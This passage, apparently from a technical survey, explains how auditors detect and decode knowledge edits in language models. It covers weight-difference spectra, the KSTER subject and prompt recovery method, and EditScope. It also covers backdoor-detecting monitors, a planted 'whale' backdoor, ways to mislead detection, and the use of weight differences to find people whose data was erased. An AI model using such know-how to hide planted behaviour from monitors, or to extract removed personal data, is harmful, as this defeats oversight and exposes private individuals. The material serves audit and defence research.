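| -0.2  -0.8 |   -->   | 0    -1   |
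```

One entry is now zero and the others have shifted. The matrix now has rank two, with singular values of 1.85 and 0.27 instead of 1.84 and 0. In a real model, software that counts every nonzero singular value could report a rank in the thousands for a single edited fact, so the examiner has to count only the values above the noise.

A rough calculation for GPT-J's matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 shows how high the noise reaches. Let s be the root-mean-square size of a weight. If the weights roughly follow a normal distribution, rounding to bf16 adds an error of about 0.0017s to each. A random matrix of this shape whose entries have size ε has a largest singular value of about

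ε(√4096 + √16384) = 192ε

which comes to about 0.33s here.

The edit has to satisfy ΔW k = r, where k is the subject's key and r is the residual, so its one singular value is at least ‖r‖/‖k‖. If W behaved like a random matrix, it would multiply the length of a typical key by √4096 · s, or 64s. If the residual is also about as long as the layer's old output for the subject, the edit's singular value is at least 64s, nearly 200 times the largest singular value of the rounding error. The rounding error has a Frobenius norm of about 14s, but that is spread over 4,096 directions, while the edit is confined to one.

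Measurements on actual edits suggest a similar margin. Youssef and colleagues found that ROME updates in GPT2-XL closely matched the largest component of the edited matrix. A match this close requires the update's singular value to be about as large as the largest one in W, or larger. By the same reasoning as above, this would put it at least 400 times above the rounding noise. The match was weak in Llama 3, so its edits are smaller relative to the weights, but they could be much smaller than those in GPT2-XL and still stand out from the noise. MEMIT has less margin because it splits the residual over several layers and its least-squares fit can fall short of the target.

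In an audit, simulating the noise is safer than relying on a formula. Altaf draws a random rounding error for every weight in both checkpoints and uses the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as the noise floor. This overstates the noise when the weights barely change, because many entries of the stored difference are exactly zero, so Altaf also counts those zeros.

Some ordinary training produces updates that are mostly below this floor. OLMo 2 1B went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO preference training, then reinforcement learning. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement-learning update were above the floor.

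Such updates can also look sparse. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92%. Much of this can come from rounding when the weights are stored. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, repeated OLMo 2's DPO stage with 32-bit master weights and then rounded the result to bf16. About 48% of the rounded weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the released model. Finding half of a matrix unchanged therefore isn't enough to show that somebody chose which half to alter.

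### When fine-tuning follows the edit

If somebody fine-tunes a model after editing it, ΔW is the sum of the two changes. Whether the edit still stands out depends on its size relative to the strongest directions of the fine-tuning update.

OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size. Based on Altaf's figures for how concentrated that update was, a similar update to GPT-J's matrix would have a largest singular value of about 44s. The edit in the calculation above had one of at least 64s, so it might stand out only slightly, and a smaller edit could disappear among the other directions. The DPO stage changed the weights by only 0.085%, which works out at about 1s, so an edit should remain obvious after that kind of training. These estimates are carried over from a different model, but they suggest that the visibility of an edit depends heavily on the amount of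 later training.

A merged LoRA adapter is easier to deal with. If it has rank 16 and covers every MLP output matrix, the difference from the base model will have rank 16 for most of these matrices and normally rank 17 for the one with a ROME edit.

Whether the edit still *works* after fine-tuning is a separate matter. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted up to 10,000 facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. Their editors included MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a related method that tries to keep its updates from affecting existing knowledge. They tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The outcomes below are for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, followed by training on commonsense questions:

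| Model and editor | Edits that worked before fine-tuning | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44–45% | 81% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove edits from a model. It nearly always weakened the edits to some degree, but full fine-tuning destroyed most of them in one model and hardly affected them in another. Losing the edit also doesn't necessarily restore the correct answer. One edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

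Edits seem to be more fragile than what the model learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL with several methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and fine-tuned it on four kinds of task. The edited models retained about 80% of a set of original facts, and fine-tuning hardly changed this, but they retained fewer of the edited facts.

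The two papers disagree about whether freezing the edited layer protects an edit during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang found that it helped. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edits lasted as well as original facts did, while training five layers centred on the edited one did the most damage. Cheng and colleagues also did a lot of damage by training only the edited layers, but freezing those layers didn't protect the edits. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate was 96% before fine-tuning, 98% after training all layers, 66% after training only the edited layers and 72% after training only the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can change, each one changes more. Another possible reason is that the other layers include those below the edit, and training these can change the subject's key so that it no longer matches the one the editor used.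 Wen and Zhang's late-layer training couldn't have had this effect.

That last experiment also shows that an edit can remain detectable in the weights after its effect has weakened. Training only the other layers leaves the edited matrices unchanged, so an examiner with the base model would still find the full low-rank difference, even though the success rate had fallen by a quarter. A suspect model may therefore contain the edit even if it gives the right answer.

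### Singular vectors as an audit tool

Auditors have also used the SVD of weight differences to look for other kinds of hidden behaviour, mostly in fine-tuned models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) observe that the strongest directions in ΔW tend to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. They therefore take the top twenty output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and another twenty from its MLP output matrix. While the model runs, they measure how closely its activations align with each direction and flag a prompt when the alignment leaves the range seen in ordinary use.

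Some models have backdoors, where a secret trigger makes them comply with harmful requests. Across nine backdoor set-ups, the method caught between 93% and 100% of triggered responses, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, where it recognised between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

The monitor can only catch a backdoor that somebody triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions into words, which requires no triggered prompts. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales. They passed each direction through a matrix that estimates its effect on the model's final output, and ranked the vocabulary by the result. A word that gave away the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would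 have to spot "whale" in a large number of word lists, so the method isn't yet a detector. It also missed backdoors when training changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream. That limitation doesn't apply to ROME and MEMIT, because they change a matrix that writes to the stream.

Neither paper tested knowledge edits. A ROME edit should be a favourable case in one respect, because its only output direction is the residual r. But r is the difference between two internal vectors and may not translate into the name of the new object.

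Methods that search weight differences find what training taught a model to respond to, whether or not the response is harmful, so a low-rank difference does not show intent. Zhong and Raghunathan's directions also picked out maths problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in official releases of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained harmless control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their search of the weight differences ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls.

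The same applies to knowledge edits. The publisher may have corrected an outdated fact or removed somebody's phone number. Some owners use locate-then-edit methods to add a fingerprint, a secret prompt with an unusual answer that lets them prove a model is theirs. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes several such schemes. In the weights, a fingerprint may look no different from a planted falsehood, so to tell them apart, an examiner has to find out what the edit makes the model say.

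## Recovering the edited subject and fact from the weight difference

An examiner who has found a low-rank weight difference, ΔW, can use it to work out which facts were edited. Sun and colleagues call their method KSTER ("key space reconstruction, then entropy reduction"). The examiner first uses ΔW to identify the edited subjects from a list of candidates, then compares the outputs of the original and edited models to find the wording of each edit. Running the recovered prompt on both models gives the original answer and the new one.

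### Turning the rows of the update into keys

Each row of a ROME update is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, the subject's key distorted by C⁻¹. For a direction x of length one, xᵀCx is the average squared size of ordinary keys along x, which *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) interprets as the density of the model's memories in that direction. Multiplying a key by C⁻¹ shrinks it where the memories are dense and stretches it where they are sparse. Multiplying by C reverses this exactly. In the 2×2 example, with C = diag(4, 1):

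```
|  0.4   1.6 |     | 4  0 |     |  1.6   1.6 |
| -0.2  -0.8 |  x  | 0  1 |  =  | -0.8  -0.8 |
```

Both rows now point along k = (1, 1).

The same multiplication works for a MEMIT batch, although this is harder to see from the formula ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, because the inverse mixes C with the new keys. Sun and colleagues separate them with the Woodbury identity, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after a low-rank change. Here it gives

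(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − C⁻¹K(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Write G for KᵀC⁻¹K. Multiplying from the left by Kᵀ gives

Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = [I − G(I + G)⁻¹] KᵀC⁻¹ = (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

where the last step replaces I with (I + G)(I + G)⁻¹. Multiplying by R from the left and by C from the right then gives

ΔW C = R (I + G)⁻¹ Kᵀ

The rows of Kᵀ are the edited keys, so every row of ΔWC is a linear combination of edited keys. If ΔW has rank N, the rows of ΔWC span the same space as the keys. The examiner doesn't need to know MEMIT's setting λ, because a different scale for C only rescales the rows.

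### Scoring the candidate subjects

The examiner then takes the SVD of ΔWC. The rank of ΔW gives N, and the row vectors of the N largest components form a basis, V_N, for the space that the keys span. After a single edit, the only basis vector gives the direction of the subject's key, but after a hundred edits each vector mixes many keys, so KSTER needs a list of candidates to check against the space.

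To test a candidate, the examiner puts the name into a generic sentence ("The mother tongue of … is"), runs the base model on it, and reads the key at the name's last token in the lowest edited layer. The score is

ρ = ‖V_Nᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

which is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's key and the space. It is 1 for a key that lies entirely in the space and 0 for a key at right angles to it. The N candidates with the highest scores are the predicted subjects.

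In the small example, suppose the edited subject has the key (1, 0.9) in the generic sentence instead of (1, 1), and an unrelated candidate has the key (0.3, 1). The edited subject scores 0.999 and the unrelated candidate scores 0.88, so the edited subject ranks first. If the examiner had not multiplied by C, the scores would have been 0.83 and 0.999, and the unrelated candidate would have ranked first.

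This method can still work after rounding. The previous section gave a coarsely rounded version of the same ΔW, with rows (0.5, 1.5) and (0, −1). After multiplication by C, its strongest row direction is still within four degrees of k. With real bf16 files, it would be sensible to discard the components of ΔW at noise level before multiplying, because C magnifies noise in the directions where ordinary keys are large.

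The generic sentence works only if a subject's key hardly depends on the words before it. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 by putting ten people's names into ten templates with different openings. For each name, the hidden states at the lowest edited layer were very similar across all ten templates, and more than half of the attention went to the name's tokens. Sun and colleagues call this subject invariance. They also repeated the whole attack with five generic sentences, including the odd "The US dollar … earns each year is". With each sentence, the attack found between 93% and 99% of the subjects in batches of 100 facts.

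### How many subjects KSTER finds

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew the edits at random from the first 2,000 entries of CounterFact or zsRE and used the subjects of all 2,000 entries as candidates. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they inserted 10, 50 or 100 facts at once and ran each setting five times. Average recall, the share of edited subjects that ranked among the top N candidates, was between 93% and 100% in every setting.

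For comparison, they tried an attacker who sees only next-token probabilities. This attacker puts each candidate into the generic sentence and picks the N candidates for which the two models' predictions differ most. The results below are for 100 facts from CounterFact:

| Model | MEMIT, from ΔW | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from ΔW | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
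| Llama 3 | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |

With only ten MEMIT edits, 88% to 96% of the subjects could still be identified from the outputs alone. In larger batches, the edits' effects on the outputs overlap, making it hard to tell an edited subject from one that the batch affected indirectly. This problem doesn't arise with the weights as long as the batch is small compared with the dimensions of the matrix. The misses seem to be narrow. In a separate experiment with 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the edited subjects had an average rank of 50.8 in the candidate list, compared with 50.5 for a perfect ranking.

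For ROME, which inserts one fact, KSTER found the subject every time, but it was tested on only thirty edits (five single-edit runs for each combination of three models and two datasets). The outputs alone were enough to find the subject in 29 of the thirty, so access to the weights makes little difference to finding the subject of a single edit.

AlphaEdit needs a variant of the method. It uses a matrix P to remove from each key the directions that existing knowledge relies on, and its update is ΔW = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹. The same rearrangement as before turns this into

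ΔW = R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀP

The rows of ΔW lie in the span of the projected keys Pk, with no C⁻¹ factor to undo. The part of a key that P removes does not affect ΔW, so two subjects whose keys differed only in that part would be indistinguishable. The examiner therefore applies P to each candidate's key before scoring it. The projected keys are enough to identify nearly all the subjects, as the table shows.

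### Finding the prompt

Knowing that somebody edited the Eiffel Tower doesn't reveal whether they changed its location or its architect. To find out, KSTER uses a side effect of how editors choose the new value. They optimise it until the model is almost certain of the new object, so on the edited prompt the model's uncertainty drops sharply. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

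H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For each recovered subject, the examiner fills in every prompt on a list and computes

score = (H_base − H_edited) / (H_edited + 10⁻⁹)

The division favours prompts on which the edited model is nearly certain. A fall in entropy from 3 to 1 scores only 2, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.01 scores 49. This helps when the base model was already fairly sure of the original answer, because entropy that starts low cannot fall far in absolute terms.

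Sun and colleagues used a list of 1,000 prompts that included the true ones. The next table gives their results for batches of 100 MEMIT edits, including how often the complete attack recovered the answer that the model gave before the edit:

| Dataset and model | Right prompt ranked first | Right prompt in top 20 | Original answer at first guess | Original answer within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
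| CounterFact, GPT-J | 50% | 99% | 35% | 78% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 51% | 94% | 32% | 74% |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 47% | 97% | 33% | 81% |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 32% | 83% | 28% | 62% |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 33% | 76% | 7% | 42% |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 8% | 55% | 25% | 65% |

KSTER is much better at naming the subject than at recovering the whole fact. On CounterFact, its first guess at the original answer is right about a third of the time. Prompt recovery is worse on zsRE, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the more complex syntax of its question-and-answer format. For AlphaEdit batches of the same size, the right prompt was among the top twenty guesses, few enough to check by hand, in 87% to 100% of cases on CounterFact and 42% to 87% on zsRE.

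Finding the right prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the right answer. With Qwen2.5 on zsRE, the top-ranked prompt was right in only 8% of cases but the first answer was right in 25%, presumably because different questions can have the same answer. With Llama 3, the prompt was right in 33% of cases but the answer in only 7%.

Sun and colleagues also ranked the prompts by the edited model's entropy alone, lowest first. On CounterFact, this put the right prompt first in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 47% to 51% for the full score, which also uses the base model. However, the two methods' rates of placing the right prompt in the top twenty differed by at most three percentage points. An examiner who already suspected a particular subject could therefore draw up a useful shortlist of prompts from the suspect checkpoint, without the base model.

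When KSTER misses the right prompt, that prompt usually ranks either between 6th and 100th or worse than 700th. The nearer misses come from edits that generalise too broadly. For example, after an edit to where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the true prompt ranked 17th, behind others such as "The headquarters of … is in" and "… was developed in". The edited model gave the new place with high confidence in answer to almost any question about location, including questions better suited to a company or a piece of software. An auditor would still learn from this list that the edit concerned a place.

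The prompts ranked below 700 come from what Sun and colleagues call confused edits. The edit makes the new object more probable, but the model's entropy rises instead of falling, so the true prompt gets a negative score. They attribute this to a conflict between the edit and the statistics in C, which keeps the layer from producing the value the editor wanted. A score based on how much the predictions changed, rather than how far they narrowed, might catch some of these edits.

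### What the examiner needs beforehand

KSTER requires both the original and the edited model. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) call this requirement strong and often unrealistic, because the original is usually unavailable after an edit, particularly when the edit was made to comply with a legal request to delete personal data. This is a good objection when a company edits a model before first releasing it. It is weaker when the model was already public before the edit, since anyone may have kept a copy of the original. Much of the editing that an outside auditor would want to check is done on models that are already public.

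The candidate list must contain the edited subject, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, but it can be very long. When they padded it to ten million entries with names from the film database IMDb, recall for 100 MEMIT edits fell by at most three percentage points. This result is encouraging for finding people but may be less informative about other subjects, because a list of people's names contains few entries that could be confused with a tower or a video game. If the list lacks the edited subject, KSTER still returns N names, so an examiner should check the scores as well as the ranking. An edited subject should score close to 1.

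The prompt list is harder to extend. Sun and colleagues added 9,000 prompts to it, written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CounterFact, the share of correct prompts in the top twenty fell by only one or two percentage points. On zsRE, it fell by three or four points for GPT-J and Llama 3, and by eleven for Qwen2.5.

KSTER also assumes that the examiner knows the editing method. In practice, the examiner needs this knowledge only to choose between multiplying ΔW by C and projecting the candidates with P. Multiplying by C should work for ROME, MEMIT and EMMET. An examiner who didn't know the method could try both and see which gives any candidates a score close to 1.

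Research on image generators suggests that the examiner can sometimes do without this knowledge. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACER, a method for identifying the concepts that a publisher has erased from an image or video model. TRACER computes ΔWᵀΔW for every changed matrix, which keeps the input side of the change and discards the output side. It then picks words one at a time from a vocabulary, each time choosing the word that best explains what the earlier picks left unexplained, and sets the cut-off where the leading candidate stops standing out. This way of counting the erased concepts doesn't rely on an exact rank, so it also works when the publisher erased them by fine-tuning.

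Across a dozen erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER recovered the exact set of erased objects in at least 94% of checkpoints. Comparing images from the base and edited models was much less reliable. With five erased concepts, it found between 16% and 52% of them, even when Deng and colleagues supplied the number of erased concepts. TRACER needs the base model and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts.

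The examiner's last requirement, an estimate of C, is easy to meet. With an estimate C′, each recovered direction is C′C⁻¹k instead of k. Sun and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct as long as the error in C′ is small compared with the angle that separates edited from unedited candidates. They usually use 100,000 text samples, but for Llama 3, recall on MEMIT edits levelled off with 100, and AlphaEdit needed only ten. For the MEMIT edits, it made no difference whether the text came from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large mixed collection.

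Even an editor needs much less data than MEMIT's original procedure uses. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT collects about 44 million keys per layer, which takes six hours for each layer of GPT-J on one GPU, but that about 32,000 keys gave nearly identical edits. An editor can't use many fewer because it has to invert C, which requires at least as many independent keys as a key has dimensions (16,384 in GPT-J). KSTER only multiplies by C, so this minimum doesn't apply to an examiner of MEMIT edits.

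A publisher may also edit a model several times before releasing it, which makes ΔW the sum of several updates. Sun and colleagues tested up to ten batches of 100 facts, and recall stayed at 94% or higher. The tests with the most edits are weak, though, because random guessing would score 50% if the 1,000 edited subjects were in a list of the usual 2,000 candidates.

### What the output side reveals about the new object

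The columns of ΔW contain information about the new answer. After a ROME edit, an examiner who has recovered the key k can multiply ΔW by k to get the residual r at its correct length. In the small example, this gives r = (2, −1). After a MEMIT batch, ΔWk still gives the change in the layer's output for one chosen subject, and adding the old output Wk gives the new output.

Neither vector is easy to turn into a word. Because r also depends on the old value, edits that move two different monuments to Rome can have quite different residuals. Still, Youssef and colleagues trained a model to recover the new object from the edited matrix without the base model, so the matrix contains enough information to identify it.

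An examiner who has completed both stages of KSTER can get the new object by prompting the edited model, so they don't need to decode the vector. If only the first stage worked, the examiner can have the original and edited models write freely about the subject and compare the results.

### Auditing an update and exposing what it removed

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators and other outsiders could use KSTER to check that an update contains only the corrections its publisher has announced. An auditor with the announced list would have an easier task than the attacker in their experiments. If the publisher declares corrections to 100 subjects and the weight difference has rank 101, the list probably omits an edit. The auditor can then remove the span of the declared keys from the rows of ΔWC and look for the subject of the remainder. Because the declared keys would be approximate,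 even an honest publisher's update would likely leave a small remainder.

The same calculation can expose the people an edit was meant to protect. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes a method that changes the MLP output matrices in every layer of GPT-J and two smaller models to stop them leaking personal data from their training text. The base model still contains that data, but an attacker would have to find it among everything else the model has memorised. If the update has the same form as MEMIT's, subtracting one model's weights from the other's reduces the search to a short list of names, and the attacker can then extract those people's data from the base model. Deng and colleagues make the same point about image generators. The original model may be able to depict many people, and the weight difference shows which of them the publisher chose to erase.

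The experiments with KSTER may overstate how well it recovers deleted facts, because edits from CounterFact and zsRE replace one confident answer with another. An edit that suppressed a phone number and left the model unsure would raise the entropy, so the search for the prompt would probably fail. The search for the subject doesn't depend on entropy, so it could still reveal the person's name. However, Sun and colleagues show that an editor can mislead the subject search without breaking the edit.

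## Detecting an edit in a single checkpoint

An examiner who has only the suspect checkpoint cannot subtract the original weights W to isolate the edit ΔW. The edited matrix W + ΔW has full rank, just as W does. Training also produces large singular values, so an edit shows up in the spectrum (the list of singular values) only if it is large enough relative to them.

### How big an edit has to be

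Random-matrix theory gives an exact threshold for a simplified case, in which the original matrix is pure noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when somebody adds a few rank-one terms to such a matrix. Suppose that it has n rows and m columns, and that its entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its largest singular value is about

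σ(√n + √m)

Now add one rank-one term with singular value θ, pointing in a random direction. If θ is below

σ(nm)^(1/4)

the largest singular value doesn't move, and its singular vectors have nothing to do with the planted term. Above this threshold, the largest singular value separates from the rest and moves to

√((θ² + nσ²)(θ² + mσ²)) / θ

In GPT2-XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. The noise therefore reaches (40 + 80)σ = 120σ, and the threshold is about 57σ. The formulas give the following values for planted terms of different sizes, where a match is the cosine of the angle between the planted vector and the one the SVD finds:

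| Size of planted term | Largest singular value | Match with planted column | Match with planted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57σ | 120σ | 0 | 0 |
| 80σ | 126σ | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 120σ | 152σ | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 160σ | 184σ | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 240σ | 256σ | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A planted term can thus be visible even if it is smaller than the largest component of the noise. The row, which has four times as many entries as the column, is harder to recover. In a ROME edit the row encodes the subject, so an examiner would learn less about the subject than about the residual.

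Edits are much harder to detect without the base model. By the earlier estimate, a ROME edit to GPT-J has a singular value of at least 64s, where s is the typical size of a weight. Subtracting the base model's weights makes such an edit obvious. But the threshold for GPT-J's 4,096 by 16,384 matrix is about 90s. If the matrix's weights were pure noise, an edit near the low end of the estimate would leave the top of the spectrum unchanged.

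MEMIT should be even harder to detect, because it divides the change for each fact among several layers, and when an edit adds several terms, each one has to exceed the threshold separately.

### Why trained weights behave differently

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of trained transformers' weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectrum of a random matrix. It finds many values outside the random range, especially in later layers and in attention query matrices, and links them to features that the model has learned.

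A working model also depends on these outliers. When Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) set them to zero in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, the model's scores on three standard benchmarks fell close to chance (*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*). Removing the same number of ordinary singular values did less damage. MLP matrices may differ in detail, but an examiner can't treat every singular value above 120σ as a sign of tampering.

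The theory also assumes that the planted term's direction is independent of the noise. ROME violates this assumption because it computes the residual r = v − Wk from W. If an update lies along W's largest component, the two add, so a term of 50σ, though below the threshold, could raise the top singular value from 120σ to 170σ. An update with the opposite sign would shrink that component instead.

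In real edits, the outcome depends heavily on the model. *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; retitled *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* for ICLR 2026) compared ROME's update with the largest component of the edited matrix. The average cosine similarity was 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3. In the noise model, a match of 0.98 would require an update larger than 160σ. In Llama 3, the second, third and fourth components all resembled the update more than the largest one did, so the edit had mixed with several existing components.

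So no fixed cut-off for singular values will work across models. Youssef and colleagues developed other tests, which check for side effects of an edit or are trained on edited matrices.

### Similarity among the rows

Every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector. If most of these multiples have the same sign, adding the matrix to W pushes most of W's rows in a common direction and makes them more alike. For example, take the identity matrix, whose rows are at right angles, and add (0.5, 0.5) to both rows:

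```
| 1  0 |       | 1.5  0.5 |
| 0  1 |  -->  | 0.5  1.5 |
```

The cosine similarity of the two rows rises from 0 to 0.6. If the second row receives (−0.5, −0.5) instead, it falls to −0.45.

Youssef and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs of rows. They write the matrix the other way round from the convention used here, so each of their rows is a column of W, which holds what one inner unit of the MLP adds to the residual stream. GPT2-XL has 6,400 of them and therefore about 20 million pairs, but an examiner doesn't have to go through them one by one. If s is the sum of all N rows after scaling each to length one, the average is

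(‖s‖² − N) / (N² − N)

In GPT2-XL, the average similarity was 0.00009 before editing. After a ROME edit it was at least 60 times higher for each of the 31 relations tested, and more than 175 times higher for edits to a city's twin city. The similarities were still tiny (0.018 at most), but they were much lower in the unedited layers, so the edited layer was easy to pick out.

GPT-J gave a weaker signal. The largest reported rise in average similarity was more than 25-fold, for edits to what something is named after, but the standard deviation for that relation was nearly five times the mean, so a few extreme edits must account for much of the rise. For most relations, the average similarity was between 8 and 16 times the unedited value.

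In Llama 3, the average similarity between rows did not rise significantly. More than 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way in the two GPT models, but in Llama 3 they were split about evenly between two opposite directions. Pairs of rows updated in the same direction became more similar, while pairs updated in opposite directions became less similar, and the effects cancelled out.

The difference may come from the MLP. In the GPT models, the activation function gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so most entries of a key can share a sign. Llama 3 computes each entry as the product of two numbers, so its entries can more easily have either sign. This is only a guess, because the update uses C⁻¹k and not the key itself. If the guess is right, the test will fail on most recent models, which have the same kind of MLP as Llama 3.

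Averaging the *squared* similarities would stop positive and negative values from cancelling. However, for rows of length one, the sum of the squared similarities equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The matrix's own large components would therefore dominate the average, which was the original difficulty.

### Counting changed predictions

Another test measures how sensitive the model is to losing the largest components of a suspect matrix. The examiner removes the top k components, puts the remaining matrix back into the model and has the model continue ordinary text. (The same operation can undo an edit, as the next section explains.) Youssef and colleagues did this for every k from 0 to 15, generating five tokens after each of 100 Wikipedia passages. They then counted the different continuations of each passage across the sixteen versions of the model.

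| Model | Unedited matrix | ROME-edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 | 1.36 | 1.84 |

The passages were unrelated to the edited facts, so the examiner doesn't need to guess which facts were edited. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the edited matrix is more sensitive because the edited fact is unnaturally prominent in it.

In GPT-J, an edit adds about one new continuation per passage, possibly because the edit had already altered most of the continuations and dropping the top components changed them back. If so, the test is measuring the edit's side effects on unrelated text, and an edit with fewer side effects would be harder to detect.

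This is the more promising of the two tests for recent models, since it gives at least some signal in Llama 3. The unedited counts are also nearly the same in both models, which is encouraging. But the experiment compares the same layer before and after editing, and an examiner with a single checkpoint has only one of those counts. They would have to compare the suspect layer with other layers, which may differ in sensitivity for reasons unrelated to editing, or with the same layer in related models.

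### Predicting the relation

An edited matrix also contains information about the kind of fact that somebody changed. Youssef and colleagues made single ROME edits from CounterFact and trained a classifier to name the relation, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters. They first reduced each matrix to 50 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions along which a set of examples varies. They then fitted a logistic regression to 50 edited matrices per relation and tested it on 50 others. The table gives its accuracy as the number of possible relations grows:

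| Number of relations | Random guessing | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 85% | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 5% | 73% | 68% | 33% |
| 30 | 4% | 65% | 57% | 27% |

Even in Llama 3, the classifier did far better than chance. It did better on a second dataset with more varied relations, which Youssef and colleagues built from the knowledge base YAGO. With fifteen relations, its accuracy in Llama 3 was 74%, compared with 44% on CounterFact. The higher accuracy makes sense if the classifier partly recognises the type of the new object, because two relations that both have cities as answers would then be harder to tell apart than a film's director and an airport's code.

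The classifier depends on the base model indirectly, through its training set. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the examples. The training matrices are all copies of the same W with different edits, so their average is W plus the average update. Subtracting this average removes W and leaves each update minus the average update, so the classifier in effect works on weight differences.

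### EditScope

EditScope, also from Youssef and colleagues, goes further by identifying the edited object. It trains the model to output the new answer whenever an edited matrix is in place, without a prompt about the fact.

The method adds five new tokens with random embeddings to the vocabulary and always uses them as the input. For each training example, it replaces W with a differently edited matrix and trains the model to output the object of that edit, so the matrix takes the place of the usual text input. Training changes only one layer of the model. If that layer contains the edited matrix, the matrix itself stays fixed.

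For the main experiments, Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 edited matrices from twenty relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested on 300 further edits from the same relations and 330 from eleven relations absent from the training data. Each matrix contained a single edit.

For ROME, EditScope identified the right object in about 99% of cases in the GPT models and more than 97% in Llama 3. These results come from training the edited layer or one before it. On unseen relations, accuracy was about two percentage points lower in GPT-J and three points lower in Llama 3. EditScope also worked well on r-ROME, so it doesn't depend on the mistake in the original ROME code.

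ROME's formula helps explain why the trained layer should come no later than the edited one. For an arbitrary input q, the edited matrix returns

Wq + r (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The residual r, which carries the new answer, appears only to the extent that q overlaps with C⁻¹k. Training a layer before the edit can change q, and can apparently produce inputs that activate edits for many different subjects. Training a layer after the edit can't change q, so the result depends on the q that the random tokens happen to produce. Accuracy fell as the trained layer moved further past the edited one.

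Youssef and colleagues attribute most of the success to overfitting by the editor. An edited model tends to produce the new object whenever something activates the edit.

They also tried editors that change several matrices. MEND trains an auxiliary network that converts a requested edit into weight changes, and here it altered six matrices. MEMIT altered five. For these tests they trained only the layer just before the edited ones, and ran each experiment three times:

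| Editor and model | Familiar relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99% | 99% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 100% | 100% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 83% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66% | 61% |

The MEND results are surprising because MEND doesn't use a closed-form update. EditScope seems to work only when an edit strongly promotes one answer, whatever formula produced it. It fails almost completely on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so the poor result for Mistral might improve with better ones.

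### Does EditScope really work without the base model?

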